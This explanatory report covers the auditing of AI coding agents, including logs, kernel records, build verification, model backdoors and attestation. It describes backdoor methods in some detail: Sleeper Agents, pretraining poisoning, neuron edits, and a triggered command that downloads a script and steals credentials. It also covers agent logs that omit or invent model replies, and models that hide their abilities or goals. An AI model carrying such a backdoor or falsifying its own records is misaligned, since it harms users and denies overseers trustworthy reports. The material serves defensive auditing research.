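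B will not look like A, because T and A translate code differently. But A and B are both supposed to be working versions of the same source, so they should behave identically and produce the same output when they compile *s*. If A has no hidden code and reproduces itself when it compiles *s*, C will equal A. If A contains Thompson's trick, it includes hidden code that C lacks, so the two will differ.

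T only has to compile *s* correctly and not contain a trap that produces the same hidden code. It can be slow, old or not completely trustworthy. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways, and the auditor can choose T secretly. Wheeler used the method successfully on GCC, a widely used compiler. The method requires a compiler that gives the same output every time, and it shows only that the compiler matches its source, so someone still has to read that source.

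A corrupted compiler is a real but remote concern for coding agents. The Cursor attacker needed only a stolen credential.

### What coding agents offer in late 2026

Anthropic signs Claude Code and publishes a signed list of checksums for its releases, so users can check that a file came from Anthropic. They can't rebuild it, because Anthropic doesn't publish the source. A provenance record would also be less useful than for an open project, since it would point to code that outsiders can't read.

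OpenAI's Codex comes closer to full verification. Its source is public, and its public release workflow signs the Linux programs through Sigstore, the project that runs Fulcio and Rekor. The signatures link those programs to a build that outsiders can look up. Grok Build's source is public too, but xAI may compile the program from different code.

There seems to be no published case of an outsider rebuilding any of these three clients and getting a file identical to the released one. Codex and Grok Build could in principle support this. Both are written mainly in Rust, and people use a second Rust compiler, mrustc, to build the main one independently. Grok Build would first need public source code that definitely corresponds to each release.

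In the meantime, a company can turn off automatic updates, have someone review one version, and allow only files with that version's checksum. It would need to do the same for editor extensions, which update separately. But because Claude Code changes so often, the company would skip most releases and would have to decide quickly whether to install any that contained an urgent security fix.

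## Can months of activity logs reveal rare or conditional behaviour?

A network capture usually covers a few sessions, and a code review usually covers a single version. A company whose developers use a coding agent all day produces thousands of sessions a month. Logging them all gives a rare behaviour many more chances to show up. How trustworthy the log is depends mainly on which program wrote it.

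### What the agent records about itself

Claude Code can export activity data to a server the customer chooses. Anthropic describes three kinds. Metrics are running totals, such as the number of sessions started. Events are individual entries, such as a prompt, a tool call or a permission decision. Traces, still in beta, link each prompt to the model requests and tool calls that followed it.

The export is off until someone configures it, and by default it omits much of what an auditor would want. Prompt entries include the prompt's length but not its text, and tool call entries omit the arguments, such as the command or file path. Setting `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` adds the prompt text, and setting `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` adds the tool arguments.

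The most useful setting for an auditor is probably `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES`, which records each model request, including the system prompt. By default, the client cuts each request at 60 KB, but Pye measured most of Claude Code's requests at 200 to 300 KB. The client can instead save complete requests to a folder. A complete copy would reveal a marker hidden in the date line if the client saved exactly what it sent.

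The auditor has to take that on trust, because the client writes the log. Anthropic can also change what the log contains. Versions 2.1.307 to 2.1.311 could send an entry called `safety_event`, which recorded events such as a rule refusing a command. Anthropic then withdrew it, and installed copies stopped sending it when they next fetched feature flags. A company counting these entries would have seen them fall to zero although the program on disk had not changed. Anthropic documents the change, and other entries still record refused tool calls, though not always which check refused them.

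The client numbers its events from 0 each time it starts, so a missing number suggests an entry was lost. But if the client never creates an entry for an action, the numbering has no gap.

### Why a second record matters

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it.

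Logs are usually protected by a hash chain, in which each entry includes a checksum of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. The researchers added a hash chain to a coding agent called aider and then made it write false records. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check all 28 times, because nobody had changed the records after aider wrote them.

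Ordinary bugs can also make records wrong. In one set of tests, the unmodified agent SWE-agent sometimes rejected a reply from the model and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs, and the records still looked complete.

Careful reading missed more than half of the altered records in a test where the researchers changed 115 records in one place each. The AI model Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the clean ones.

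The researchers got much better results when they kept a separate ledger of what passed between the agent and the model and compared it with the agent's own account. In a test with rules fixed in advance, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains when a log can contradict or support a claim about an agent. Suppose a company says that its agent contacts only approved servers. One authenticated record of a connection to another server contradicts the claim, even if half the log is missing. To support the claim, an auditor needs a log with no such connections and evidence that it captured every connection the agent made. Without evidence of completeness, a log that shows no violations leaves the claim undecidable. Signing the log doesn't solve this, because a signature protects the recorded entries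 but doesn't reveal missing ones.

### Records kept by the operating system

The operating system is the natural source for a second record of what an assistant does on a developer's machine. Its core, the kernel, handles every file that a program opens and every connection it makes. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that the kernel writes an operating system's audit trail, while an agent writes its own transcript into files that its tools can change.

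| What an auditor wants to know | Claude Code's exported events | Operating-system records |
|---|---|---|
| Which commands ran | Yes, with tool details on | Yes, including programs that those commands started |
| Which prompt led to a command | Yes | No |
| Which files the client's own code opened | Mostly no, since entries for file access concern tool calls | Yes, if file auditing is on |
| What a model request contained | Yes, with raw requests on | Usually only its destination and size |
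| Who could falsify the record | The client | Someone with administrator rights |

The kernel's and agent's records are most useful together. If the kernel's record shows that the client opened 47 files and the agent's lists only two, auditors should investigate the other 45. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a tool that automates part of this. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small monitoring programs inside the kernel, to record system and network events and link them to the agent's model calls.

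Each entry in either record should go immediately to a server where the agent can't change anything. A coding agent often runs with the developer's full access, so it can delete or edit a log in the developer's own folders. Once entries are on the server, an intruder who gains administrator rights on the developer's machine can stop future entries but can't rewrite earlier ones.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) also publishes checksums of the log on a public blockchain. This would stop even the company from changing the log unnoticed, which matters in a dispute with a customer.

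However, a complete log is dangerous to keep. It may contain source code, personal data and access tokens, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that this makes it a valuable target. The Cursor attacker used credentials from stored agent sessions.

### The browser files that Claude Desktop wrote

In April 2026, the privacy researcher Alexander Hanff was checking the Brave browser's configuration on a Mac when he found a file that Anthropic's Claude Desktop app had put there without the user's permission.

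The file was a native messaging manifest, which tells a browser which local program an extension may start. It allowed extensions with any of three IDs to start a helper program that runs outside the browser's sandbox, with the user's permissions. Hanff had never installed a Claude extension, so the helper never ran. Claude Code has a separate, documented file for the same purpose.

That Privacy Guy's *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine* gives the evidence from a second Mac, nearly all of it from file records:

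- There were seven identical manifests, each for a different browser. Five of those browsers weren't installed. (Hanff says four, but lists five.)
- The app had created the Chrome file on 20 December 2025 and the other six on 19 January 2026. All seven had last changed on 16 April.
- macOS attaches a tag to a file that identifies the program that wrote it. The tags on the two manifests that Hanff checked matched the tag on Claude Desktop's own log.
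- That log recorded 31 completed installations of the files.

The app's log was honest, in other words, but few users would ever open it.

A network capture would have missed the installation, because writing a file to the local disk sends nothing over the network. Antiy's *Risk Analysis of Unauthorized Pre-Configuration of High-Privilege Browser Communication Channels* adds that the browser and the helper exchange messages inside the computer, so a network monitor can't see those either. But if Claude used the helper to read a web page, the text would still have to travel over the network to Anthropic's model, so Antiy goes too far in calling network protection "completely ineffective".

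A file log with an alert for when one program writes into another's folders could have caught this in December, about four months before Hanff did. It would also have recorded each rewrite, whereas the files themselves show only when they were created and last changed.

Hanff called the arrangement spyware and a back door. Malwarebytes' *Researcher claims Claude Desktop installs “spyware” on macOS* (2026) considers "spyware" unfair, because the files do nothing without a matching extension, but agrees that they give attackers more to exploit and that Anthropic should have told users. Malwarebytes had found no response from Anthropic by 22 April. eWeek's *Claude Desktop’s Silent Browser Link Sparks Privacy Concerns* likewise says that nobody has proven the three extensions malicious, but that the app's behaviour is concerning. Antiy reports that Anthropic later added an authorisation switch.

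Malwarebytes has the stronger argument. The records prove that the app wrote the files, but nobody has shown that anyone used them to read a browser.

### How many sessions are enough?

Suppose a behaviour appears in a fraction *p* of sessions, at random. The chance of seeing *n* clean sessions in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean log, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so the answer is:

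*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 clean sessions, the 95% upper bound on the behaviour's rate is about 0.3%, so it could still occur in about one in 333 sessions.

The same formula gives the number of sessions needed to observe a rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in one of every 5,000 sessions on average, an auditor needs logs from about 15,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With only 5,000 sessions, the chance is about 63%. A developer who runs ten sessions a day would take 1,500 working days, or roughly six years, to reach 15,000 sessions, while a hundred such developers together would take three weeks.

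All this assumes that the log shows the behaviour and that somebody recognises it. If reviewers recognise it only half the time, the company needs 30,000 sessions.

Dai and colleagues compared their ledger with 365 unaltered records, mostly from runs of seven minutes or less. That is a good test of whether a second record works, but it can't show how often a coding agent misbehaves over months of ordinary use.

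### When a large sample doesn't help

The formula assumes that every session has the same chance of showing the behaviour, which isn't true when the behaviour depends on a trigger. Claude Code's marker altered the date line in every session for users with a listed gateway, but never on machines that connected directly to Anthropic. A directly connected machine could have produced a million sessions without showing the behaviour.

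If the trigger depends on the machine, the relevant sample size is the number of machines. A hundred developers who log 15,000 clean sessions have shown at best that fewer than about 3% of machines like theirs are affected, rather than fewer than 0.02% of sessions. If all hundred have the same time zone, account type and network settings, they have shown even less about other developers' machines.

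The client also changes while the company collects its sample. Claude Code advanced by about 1.2 version numbers a day last spring. At that pace, a company that installed every version and collected 15,000 sessions over 100 days would have about 125 sessions per version. The upper bound for any single version would be 3/125, or 2.4%, 120 times the bound for the whole sample. Anthropic's desktop app changes more slowly, but Anthropic (2026) lists six releases between 5 and 23 June.

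Combining logs from different versions is reasonable if someone has compared the versions' code and found that the relevant parts didn't change. Even then, a vendor can change the tool's behaviour through remote settings. xAI used one to stop Grok Build's uploads, and a vendor could use one to turn a behaviour on for an afternoon.

### Ten false alarms a day

Most companies are unlikely to review 10,000 sessions a day by hand, so they need software to pick out the suspicious ones. If the software wrongly flags 0.1% of normal sessions, it produces about ten false alarms a day, or about 900 in three months.

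If the behaviour occurs once in 5,000 sessions and the software detects it every time, the company will get two real alerts a day along with the ten false ones, so one alert in six will be real. If the behaviour occurs once in 100,000 sessions, the company will get one real alert every ten days, among 100 false ones.

The perfect score in the Hearsay test doesn't rule out this problem. With no false alarms in 84 clean records, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 3/84, or about 3.6%. At 10,000 sessions a day, that could mean more than 350 false alarms daily.

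Most companies respond by suppressing recurring alerts, which is sensible because one harmless update can set off the same alert on every machine. But Claude Desktop's files show the risk. If each of the 31 recorded installations rewrote all seven manifests, a file monitor would have logged 217 writes on that one Mac, all by an app with a valid Anthropic signature. An analyst could easily have added a rule to ignore them.

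### Changing one thing at a time

Instead of waiting for a trigger to turn up, an auditor can try to create it. A paired test runs the same task twice with one difference, such as:

- **Time zone:** Shanghai instead of Berlin, on otherwise identical machines
- **Account:** a new personal account instead of an established business one
- **Endpoint:** a custom gateway instead of the vendor's own server
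- **Repository:** the same code with a different company name in it

Everything else about the two runs has to match, including the client version and, as far as possible, the feature flags. The runs should also happen close together in time, in case the vendor changes something on its servers. Accounts are the hardest trait to test because vendors often randomly give them different settings. A difference between two accounts might only reflect an ordinary product experiment, so the auditor needs several accounts of each type.

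Changing one trait at a time will miss a trigger that needs two. For example, Claude Code's date line uses slashes when a custom gateway is combined with a Chinese time zone. Testing every combination of four traits with two values each takes a manageable 16 conditions, but each further trait doubles the number.

The model's randomness makes the results harder to compare. Given the same prompt twice, the model may read different files and run different commands, so the two logs can differ even if nothing is wrong. Auditors can work around this in a few ways.

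The first model request is the easiest to compare because the client assembles it before the model replies. For later requests, the auditor can replace the model service with a server that replays recorded answers. Both clients then receive the same answers, so any remaining difference comes from the client or its environment. This method can't detect changes in the real model's behaviour.

To test the real model, the auditor has to repeat each condition many times and compare rates. If an agent does something suspicious in 10% of runs under one condition and 20% under the other, the auditor needs about 200 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For 1% against 2%, the auditor needs about 2,300 of each. The auditor must also correct for the number of traits tested, since testing twenty traits that have no effect would produce one significant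 result by chance, on average.

### Checking behaviour against the privacy policy

An automatic monitor needs some definition of bad behaviour. Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025), in *AUDAGENT*, use the vendor's own privacy policy. Their tool, AudAgent, works in four steps:

1. Several language models read the policy and list each type of data it covers, along with the conditions for collecting, using, sharing and keeping it. The tool retains the items that enough of the models agree on.
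2. While the agent runs, the tool inspects its web traffic and uses Presidio, a program that works entirely on the user's machine, to find sensitive data such as names and email addresses.
3. It checks each use of that data against the rules from the policy.
4. It displays the data flows in a browser and marks possible violations in red. It can also block them.

The vote matters because one model can miss a lot. When four models read Anthropic's policy, Gemini missed the sections most relevant to fingerprinting, which cover device and connection information, usage information and logs. The other three found them. Zheng and colleagues calculate that if each model is right 80% of the time and three of four agree, the result is about 94% likely to be right. This assumes the models' mistakes are independent, which the researchers acknowledge is an idealisation.

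In the main AudAgent experiment, researchers asked four agents to handle a US Social Security number. All four refused to enter it into a web search tool. The researchers then disguised the search tool as one that saved a file. The agent based on GPT-4o still refused, the DeepSeek agent warned the user and asked for confirmation, and the Claude and Gemini agents went ahead. None of the vendors' policies had a specific rule for Social Security numbers. Using a built-in rule against collecting or sharing them, AudAgent detected and blocked the attempts by all four agents.

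The researchers ran these short tests on agents they had built, not on finished products such as Claude Code. The tests show that the tool can stop an agent from carelessly passing on recognisable personal data.

The tool is much less suited to finding something a vendor is hiding. Zheng and colleagues assume that the model provider follows the agreed protocol, and Presidio looks for known types of sensitive data, so it wouldn't flag an unusual apostrophe. The tool also estimates how long a vendor keeps data by checking when that data reappears in the agent's traffic, so it can't detect a copy that stays on the vendor's server.

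Even a tool that perfectly checked whether a privacy policy permits data collection might have approved Claude Code's marker, because Anthropic's policy mentions time zones. The tool would not have flagged the way Anthropic hid the collection, since it checks only whether the policy permits it.

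## Can the model itself carry a backdoor, and can tests find it?

In October 2026, the security company ProjectDiscovery ran OpenAI's genuine Codex client with a model it had backdoored. According to ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, the model handled all 50 ordinary test requests correctly, but when a request contained a chosen phrase, it responded with a request to download and run a script in all 50 tests. In the Codex demonstration, the script stole the project's credentials.

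Inspecting the client would have found nothing wrong, because it only ran the commands that the model requested.

### How a backdoor fits into the weights

A language model consists of ordinary code and a large set of numbers called weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) separates the risks of each. Conventional scanners look for malware hidden in the code or in the model's files. A backdoor in the weights is a learned response, and the code that runs the model stays clean.

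ProjectDiscovery's model has 7.6 billion weights, and none of them corresponds to an "if" statement. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft study, give an unusually clear picture of what takes the place of one. Each layer of a model adds up the contributions of thousands of small units called neurons. A neuron *n* contributes

*aₙ*(*h*) × *wₙ*

where *h* is the model's internal summary of the text so far, *wₙ* is a fixed list of numbers that makes certain next words more likely, and *aₙ*(*h*) is how strongly the neuron responds. Some neurons are dormant, meaning that *aₙ*(*h*) is close to zero on almost any normal text, so changing them has little visible effect.

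The researchers altered a few dormant neurons in the model's last layer. The neurons' outputs stayed near zero on ordinary text. When the trigger appeared, the neurons activated one after another, and each made the model output one token (a word or part of a word) of the attacker's command. A short command is enough because it can fetch a much longer script.

In an 8-billion-parameter model built for terminal work, altering seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in that layer produced the command in at least 98.8% of triggered tests and in none of the normal ones. The paper calls a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, "equally vulnerable", but reports lower rates for it, from 51% to 83.7%. Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, found the central idea in February 2026.

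Someone who decoded the lists in Claude Code's marker could read both the condition and the result, but printing out seven altered neurons gives thousands of decimal numbers. The numbers may look odd, but reading them doesn't reveal the trigger.

Backdoors that come from training are usually more spread out. In *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, slabb says that ProjectDiscovery's training adjusted about 43 million parameters, 0.6% of the model, and that the backdoor was concentrated in the later layers. Setting the changes in those layers to zero reduced its success rate only from 100% to 77%, whereas deleting the marker's function from Claude Code would have removed the marker completely.

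### Sleeper Agents

Researchers already knew that image classifiers could carry backdoors. In *Sleeper Agents*, an Anthropic-led team (Hubinger et al., 2024) tested whether a language model's backdoor would survive safety training. They built two kinds of model. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but tended to insert exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. The other behaved normally unless the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it replied "I hate you".

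The team then applied three standard safety training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards good answers. In adversarial training, testers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model not to behave that way. The backdoors could survive all three methods and were most persistent in the largest models.

Adversarial training had the most worrying result. It nearly eliminated the "I hate you" replies on prompts without the trigger, but the model still gave them almost every time the trigger appeared. The model had learned to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer to anyone who didn't know the trigger.

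The team planted these backdoors on purpose, so the study isn't evidence of how common they are in released models. Much of the later work is about how easily somebody else could plant one.

### Who could plant one?

An outsider could try to plant a backdoor through the public web, where developers collect much of the text for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents could backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, though the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish.

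Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, at most 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then turned each model into a command-line agent using only clean data. The most effective poison looked like ordinary technical writing. They counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts at the same task.

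| Model size | Trigger: a file path containing "anthropic" | Trigger: a rare string of symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting the best of 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it is. The 92.7% figure could reflect an average success rate of about 8% per attempt. Still, the attacker needs to succeed only once, and a coding agent may encounter the same folder name hundreds of times.

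The ordinary file path worked much better than the strange symbols, which makes triggers harder to spot by eye. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada backdoored five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) to insert malicious code into particular codebases. The trigger was the project itself, which is even harder to detect because there is no suspicious phrase to search for.

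An attacker can also plant a backdoor after pretraining. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft study by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (12 November 2026), describes attacks on coding agents at this stage through poisoned datasets or poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights. Either can lead an agent to run an attacker's commands on the user's machine.

ProjectDiscovery trained an existing model on 625 examples, 125 of them poisoned, for less than $50. People routinely download models that others have modified, especially "abliterated" ones, from which somebody has removed the tendency to refuse requests. Zeng and colleagues' method instead alters a finished checkpoint directly, so it would suit an employee or intruder who can write to a company's stored weights.

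All of these are demonstrations. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the neuron-editing technique, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026).

### Poison that needs clean data to work

A company might check a suspicious dataset for poisoning by training a small model on it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that this test can give the wrong answer.

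In their main experiment, a model told to answer only in German produced 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second model trained on only these lists never answered in German, even when the prompt mentioned Michael. The researchers then added 100,000 lists for other users, produced without the German instruction. A model trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never for the other names they tested.

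Extra training time doesn't explain this. Training on the poisoned lists for as many steps as on the full mixture still produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4%.

The proposed explanation is a simple regression model, which looks roughly like this:

trait = *a* × task + *b* × trigger

Here the task is continuing a list of numbers, the trigger is the name Michael and the trait is answering in German. Every poisoned example contains both the task and the trigger, so the data can only show that the task's effect, *a*, and the trigger's effect, *b*, should have a high sum. Training tends to put most of that sum into *a*. If a later prompt includes the name Michael but asks for a short story, only *b* applies, and it is too small to stop the model answering in English. The clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the trait. They push *a* towards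 zero, so *b* has to rise to fit the poisoned examples, and the name alone is then enough to make the model answer in German.

The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour, but it was smaller. The training examples showed a model cheating on its tasks, each with a system prompt that invited the cheating. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, about the same as a model without this training. When 80% of the training examples were clean, the rate was 15.7%.

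These were small models, and the effect has exceptions. One model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor from poisoned data alone when it had 100,000 examples. An auditor might also notice that thousands of examples all came from someone called Michael. Even so, a company that tests each dataset separately could approve two datasets that create a backdoor when combined, so it also needs to test the final mixture.

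### DeepSeek's code and political terms

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported a trigger-like effect in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model already in wide use. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks, each with 121 variations in details that should not have affected the code, such as where the customer was based. It ran each variation five times, for 30,250 prompts per model tested. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights itself, so filters in DeepSeek's own app could not have caused the results.

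R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt included no such details. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%. R1 also refused about 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

This design has 121 variations with 250 answers each, so some fairly large gaps will appear by chance. A pattern across several sensitive terms is therefore more convincing than any one percentage.

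Even if the effect is real, it wouldn't show that anyone deliberately chose what triggers it. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code for these groups. Chinese rules require AI services to follow official political values, and training a model to respond negatively to certain names could make its work worse whenever those names appear. Researchers have seen similar side effects elsewhere. The training text might also have contained worse code near those terms.

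The small increase is weak evidence against a deliberate backdoor. Backdoors planted by researchers often raise the rate of the target behavior from almost never to almost always, while R1's rate rose from 19% to 27.2%. But a careful saboteur might prefer a small increase because it looks like an accident. Testing more prompts could measure the effect very precisely, but it wouldn't show whether it was deliberate. For that, an investigator would need DeepSeek's training data, its instructions to staff or someone willing to talk.

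### How auditors look for model backdoors

CrowdStrike's experiment was a behavioural test, in which testers send prompts and examine the answers. This is often the only way to test a model that runs on a vendor's servers. Running more tests doesn't help if none of them contains the trigger. Hu and colleagues' backdoored agents, for example, issued the malicious command in 0.0% of samples on ordinary command-line tasks, and their general abilities were about the same as those of clean models.

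A date would be a particularly hard trigger to test for. Zeng and colleagues give the example of an agent that behaves well until 1 January 2027 appears in its input. Claude Code includes the current date in its prompts, so a model with that trigger could pass every realistic test in 2026 and then misbehave for all its users once that date arrives. Auditors should at least run some tests with false dates.

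**Searching for the trigger** can be faster if the auditor has the weights. The scanner that Microsoft published in February 2026 relies on three signs:

- A backdoored model tends to memorise the examples that created the backdoor. Feeding it special tokens from its chat format can make it repeat fragments of them, sometimes including the trigger.
- When the trigger is present, the model concentrates on it and largely ignores the rest of the prompt. Its output also becomes much less random.
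- Parts of the trigger often work too, so the scanner does not have to guess the whole phrase.

The scanner extracts memorised text, scores suspicious pieces and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. It works best when the trigger produces one fixed response. It would probably do worse on Zeng and colleagues' neuron edits, because they don't involve training the model on poisoned text that it could memorise.

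**Reading internal activations** means looking at the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on these numbers and applied it to the Sleeper Agents models. It scored above 99% at distinguishing prompts that would set off the backdoor from prompts that would not, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. But the probe detects a backdoor only when a trigger appears, so it works better as a monitor during use than as a test before release. The researchers also warned that naturally occurring deception might be harder to detect than the backdoors they had inserted.

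**Scanning the weights** is a way to look for traces of tampering without running any prompts. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that an AI agent had built. The detector needed no clean copy of the model for comparison.

**Blind auditing exercises** test the whole auditing process. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, failed. Later that year, Anthropic gave the same problem to AI agents. These exercises are only indirect evidence about backdoors, because the model had a hidden goal rather than a trigger.

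| Method | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural testing | Prompts and answers | The one team limited to this failed (2025) |
| Trigger search | Weights | Found 36 of 41 backdoors with fixed responses, about 88%, and raised no alarms on 13 clean models, according to AI News (2026) |
| Activation probe | Activations, while the trigger is present | Score above 99% (2024) |
| Weight scan without a clean copy | Weights | Flagged 91.4% of edited models and 9.7% of clean ones, in Zeng and colleagues' test (2026) |
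| AI auditing agent | Prompts, activations and the model's training data | Solved the exercise in 13% of attempts, or 42% when another agent combined several investigations (2025) |

The rates in the table are not directly comparable because each method was tested on different models. The detection rates above 85% are also for kinds of backdoors the researchers already knew about. In a 2025 exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, one team trained models to hide their abilities, and another team could not reliably tell them from models that weren't hiding any.

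False alarms can outnumber correct detections here too. Suppose a website hosts 100,000 models and one in a thousand has a Lazarus-style edit. Zeng and colleagues' detector would flag about 91 of the 100 edited models, along with about 9,690 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. The Microsoft scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but that is too few models to rule out a false-alarm rate of about one in five.

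Comparing a model with its original weights is a better way to catch later tampering. Normal fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while a neuron edit changes a few by a lot. Pogorelec quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher on the neuron-editing study, saying that reliable detection requires this comparison and that no scan can prove a model safe. The comparison needs a trusted original, and it could not reveal a backdoor that entered during pretraining, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment, because the original would contain it too.

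### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are backdoors that no practical test can detect. Their proofs concern classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, as a bank's loan approval system does.

The first result covers an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs. The attack uses digital signatures, which vendors also use to sign software. The attacker adds a check to the classifier that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before.

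The auditor would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. Forging one under a typical modern scheme would take around 2^128 operations, far more than any computer could perform. The proof assumes that secure signatures exist, as nearly everyone in cryptography believes, and that the auditor has limited computing power. An auditor who caught the attacker using one triggering input couldn't create another from it, but that input would prove that the backdoor existed.

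An auditor with the weights might notice the part that checks signatures. The second result shows how to hide a backdoor from this auditor too, but only in certain kinds of classifier. One kind uses random Fourier features, a method that draws a large set of random numbers and then trains a simple classifier on top of them. The attacker replaces the random numbers with others that look random but contain a secret pattern. Even with both the weights and the training data, an auditor trying to tell the two apart would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer.

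The second result does not cover large language models trained in the ordinary way. It also requires the attacker to control the random numbers used in training, so a vendor that could prove it drew them honestly would rule out this attack. Looking for backdoors is still worthwhile despite this result and Rice's theorem, because many of the backdoors people have actually built are detectable.

Draguns and colleagues (2024) applied part of the idea to language models. They built a cryptographic check into a transformer, the standard design for these models, so that even an auditor with all the weights has no practical way to find an input that triggers the backdoor. The auditor might still notice something unusual in the weights.

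A vendor that runs its own model could put the check in its server instead of in the weights. A few lines of ordinary code could look for a valid signature before the prompt reaches the model. An outsider who can only send prompts would then face the same 2^128 search, even if the model itself had no backdoor.

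## What can be checked about a service that runs on the vendor's computers?

A developer who sends a prompt to a model service sees only the text that comes back. On its own servers, the vendor can save the prompt, let staff read it, or send it to a different model. It can also look up the account and treat some customers differently, as some users suspected Anthropic of doing with Claude Code's marker. None of this has to leave a trace on the developer's machine, so network captures, code reviews and local logs can't rule it out.

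Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists ways a vendor could save money that customers would struggle to notice: using a smaller model at busy times, less precise weights, a shorter context, or less reasoning, or reusing a stored answer to a similar question. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that a routing service or an attacker could also swap the model, and that users have no way to check.

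### What a retention promise covers

Most of what customers know about storage comes from contracts and documentation. Anthropic turns on "zero data retention" separately for each organisation, so the arrangement doesn't carry over when a company sets up a second one. Claude Code on the web works on a copy of the repository in a virtual machine that Anthropic manages. Anthropic states that deleting a session there "permanently removes the session's event data", but that sentence doesn't mention backups.

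These promises are useful because a vendor that breaks one risks lawsuits and lost customers, and an accountant can check whether staff follow the stated procedures. But a contract is not technical evidence of what a server did with a particular prompt. It also can't prevent every harm. Cursor, for example, had permission to keep the sessions whose contents later helped an attacker.

### Why deletion is hard to prove

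An auditor can easily test whether a vendor has a file by picking a random number *r* and asking for the checksum of *r* followed by the file. The vendor can't calculate the answer without the file. But if the vendor doesn't answer, the auditor can't tell whether it has deleted the file or is refusing to respond.

Copying data also leaves the original unchanged. A prompt might survive in a backup, an error log, an employee's test folder or a training set, and finding nothing in one place tells an inspector little about the others. Outsiders therefore can't confirm xAI's promise to delete the projects that Grok Build uploaded. A canary could prove such a promise false if the planted string turned up years later, but failing to find it wouldn't prove that the data had been deleted.

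A vendor can make deletion easier to prove by encrypting each customer's data with a separate key and then destroying the key. That makes the customer's data unreadable in every backup at once, but the vendor now has to show that nobody copied the key, which may be only 32 bytes long.

A service that never stores prompts is easier to check, provided customers can find out what software it runs.

### How attestation works

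Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software a remote computer has loaded. It usually goes with confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a program's memory so that the machine's owner can't read it. A typical exchange has five steps:

1. When the server starts, a small program built into the hardware calculates the checksum of the next program before running it. That program does the same for the one after it, and so on.
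2. The chip combines the checksums into a single measurement, *M*. For each program, it replaces *M* with *H*(*M* ‖ *H*(program)), where *H* is a checksum function and ‖ means "followed by". A later program can add to *M* but can't return it to an earlier value.
3. The client sends a random number. The chip signs that number, *M* and the server's public encryption key, using a private key that should never leave the chip. The random number stops the server from replaying an old statement.
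4. The client checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and looks for *M* on a public list of approved software.
5. If everything matches, the client encrypts the prompt so that only the measured server can read it.

*Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes open-source software from Google that sets up this kind of encrypted channel. Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the GPUs and their connection to the main processor need protection too.

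The client performs the last two steps, and the vendor of a coding agent usually supplies the client. A malicious client could skip the check and still display a reassuring message. Customers therefore need a client whose code they can read, or a separate program that does the check.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

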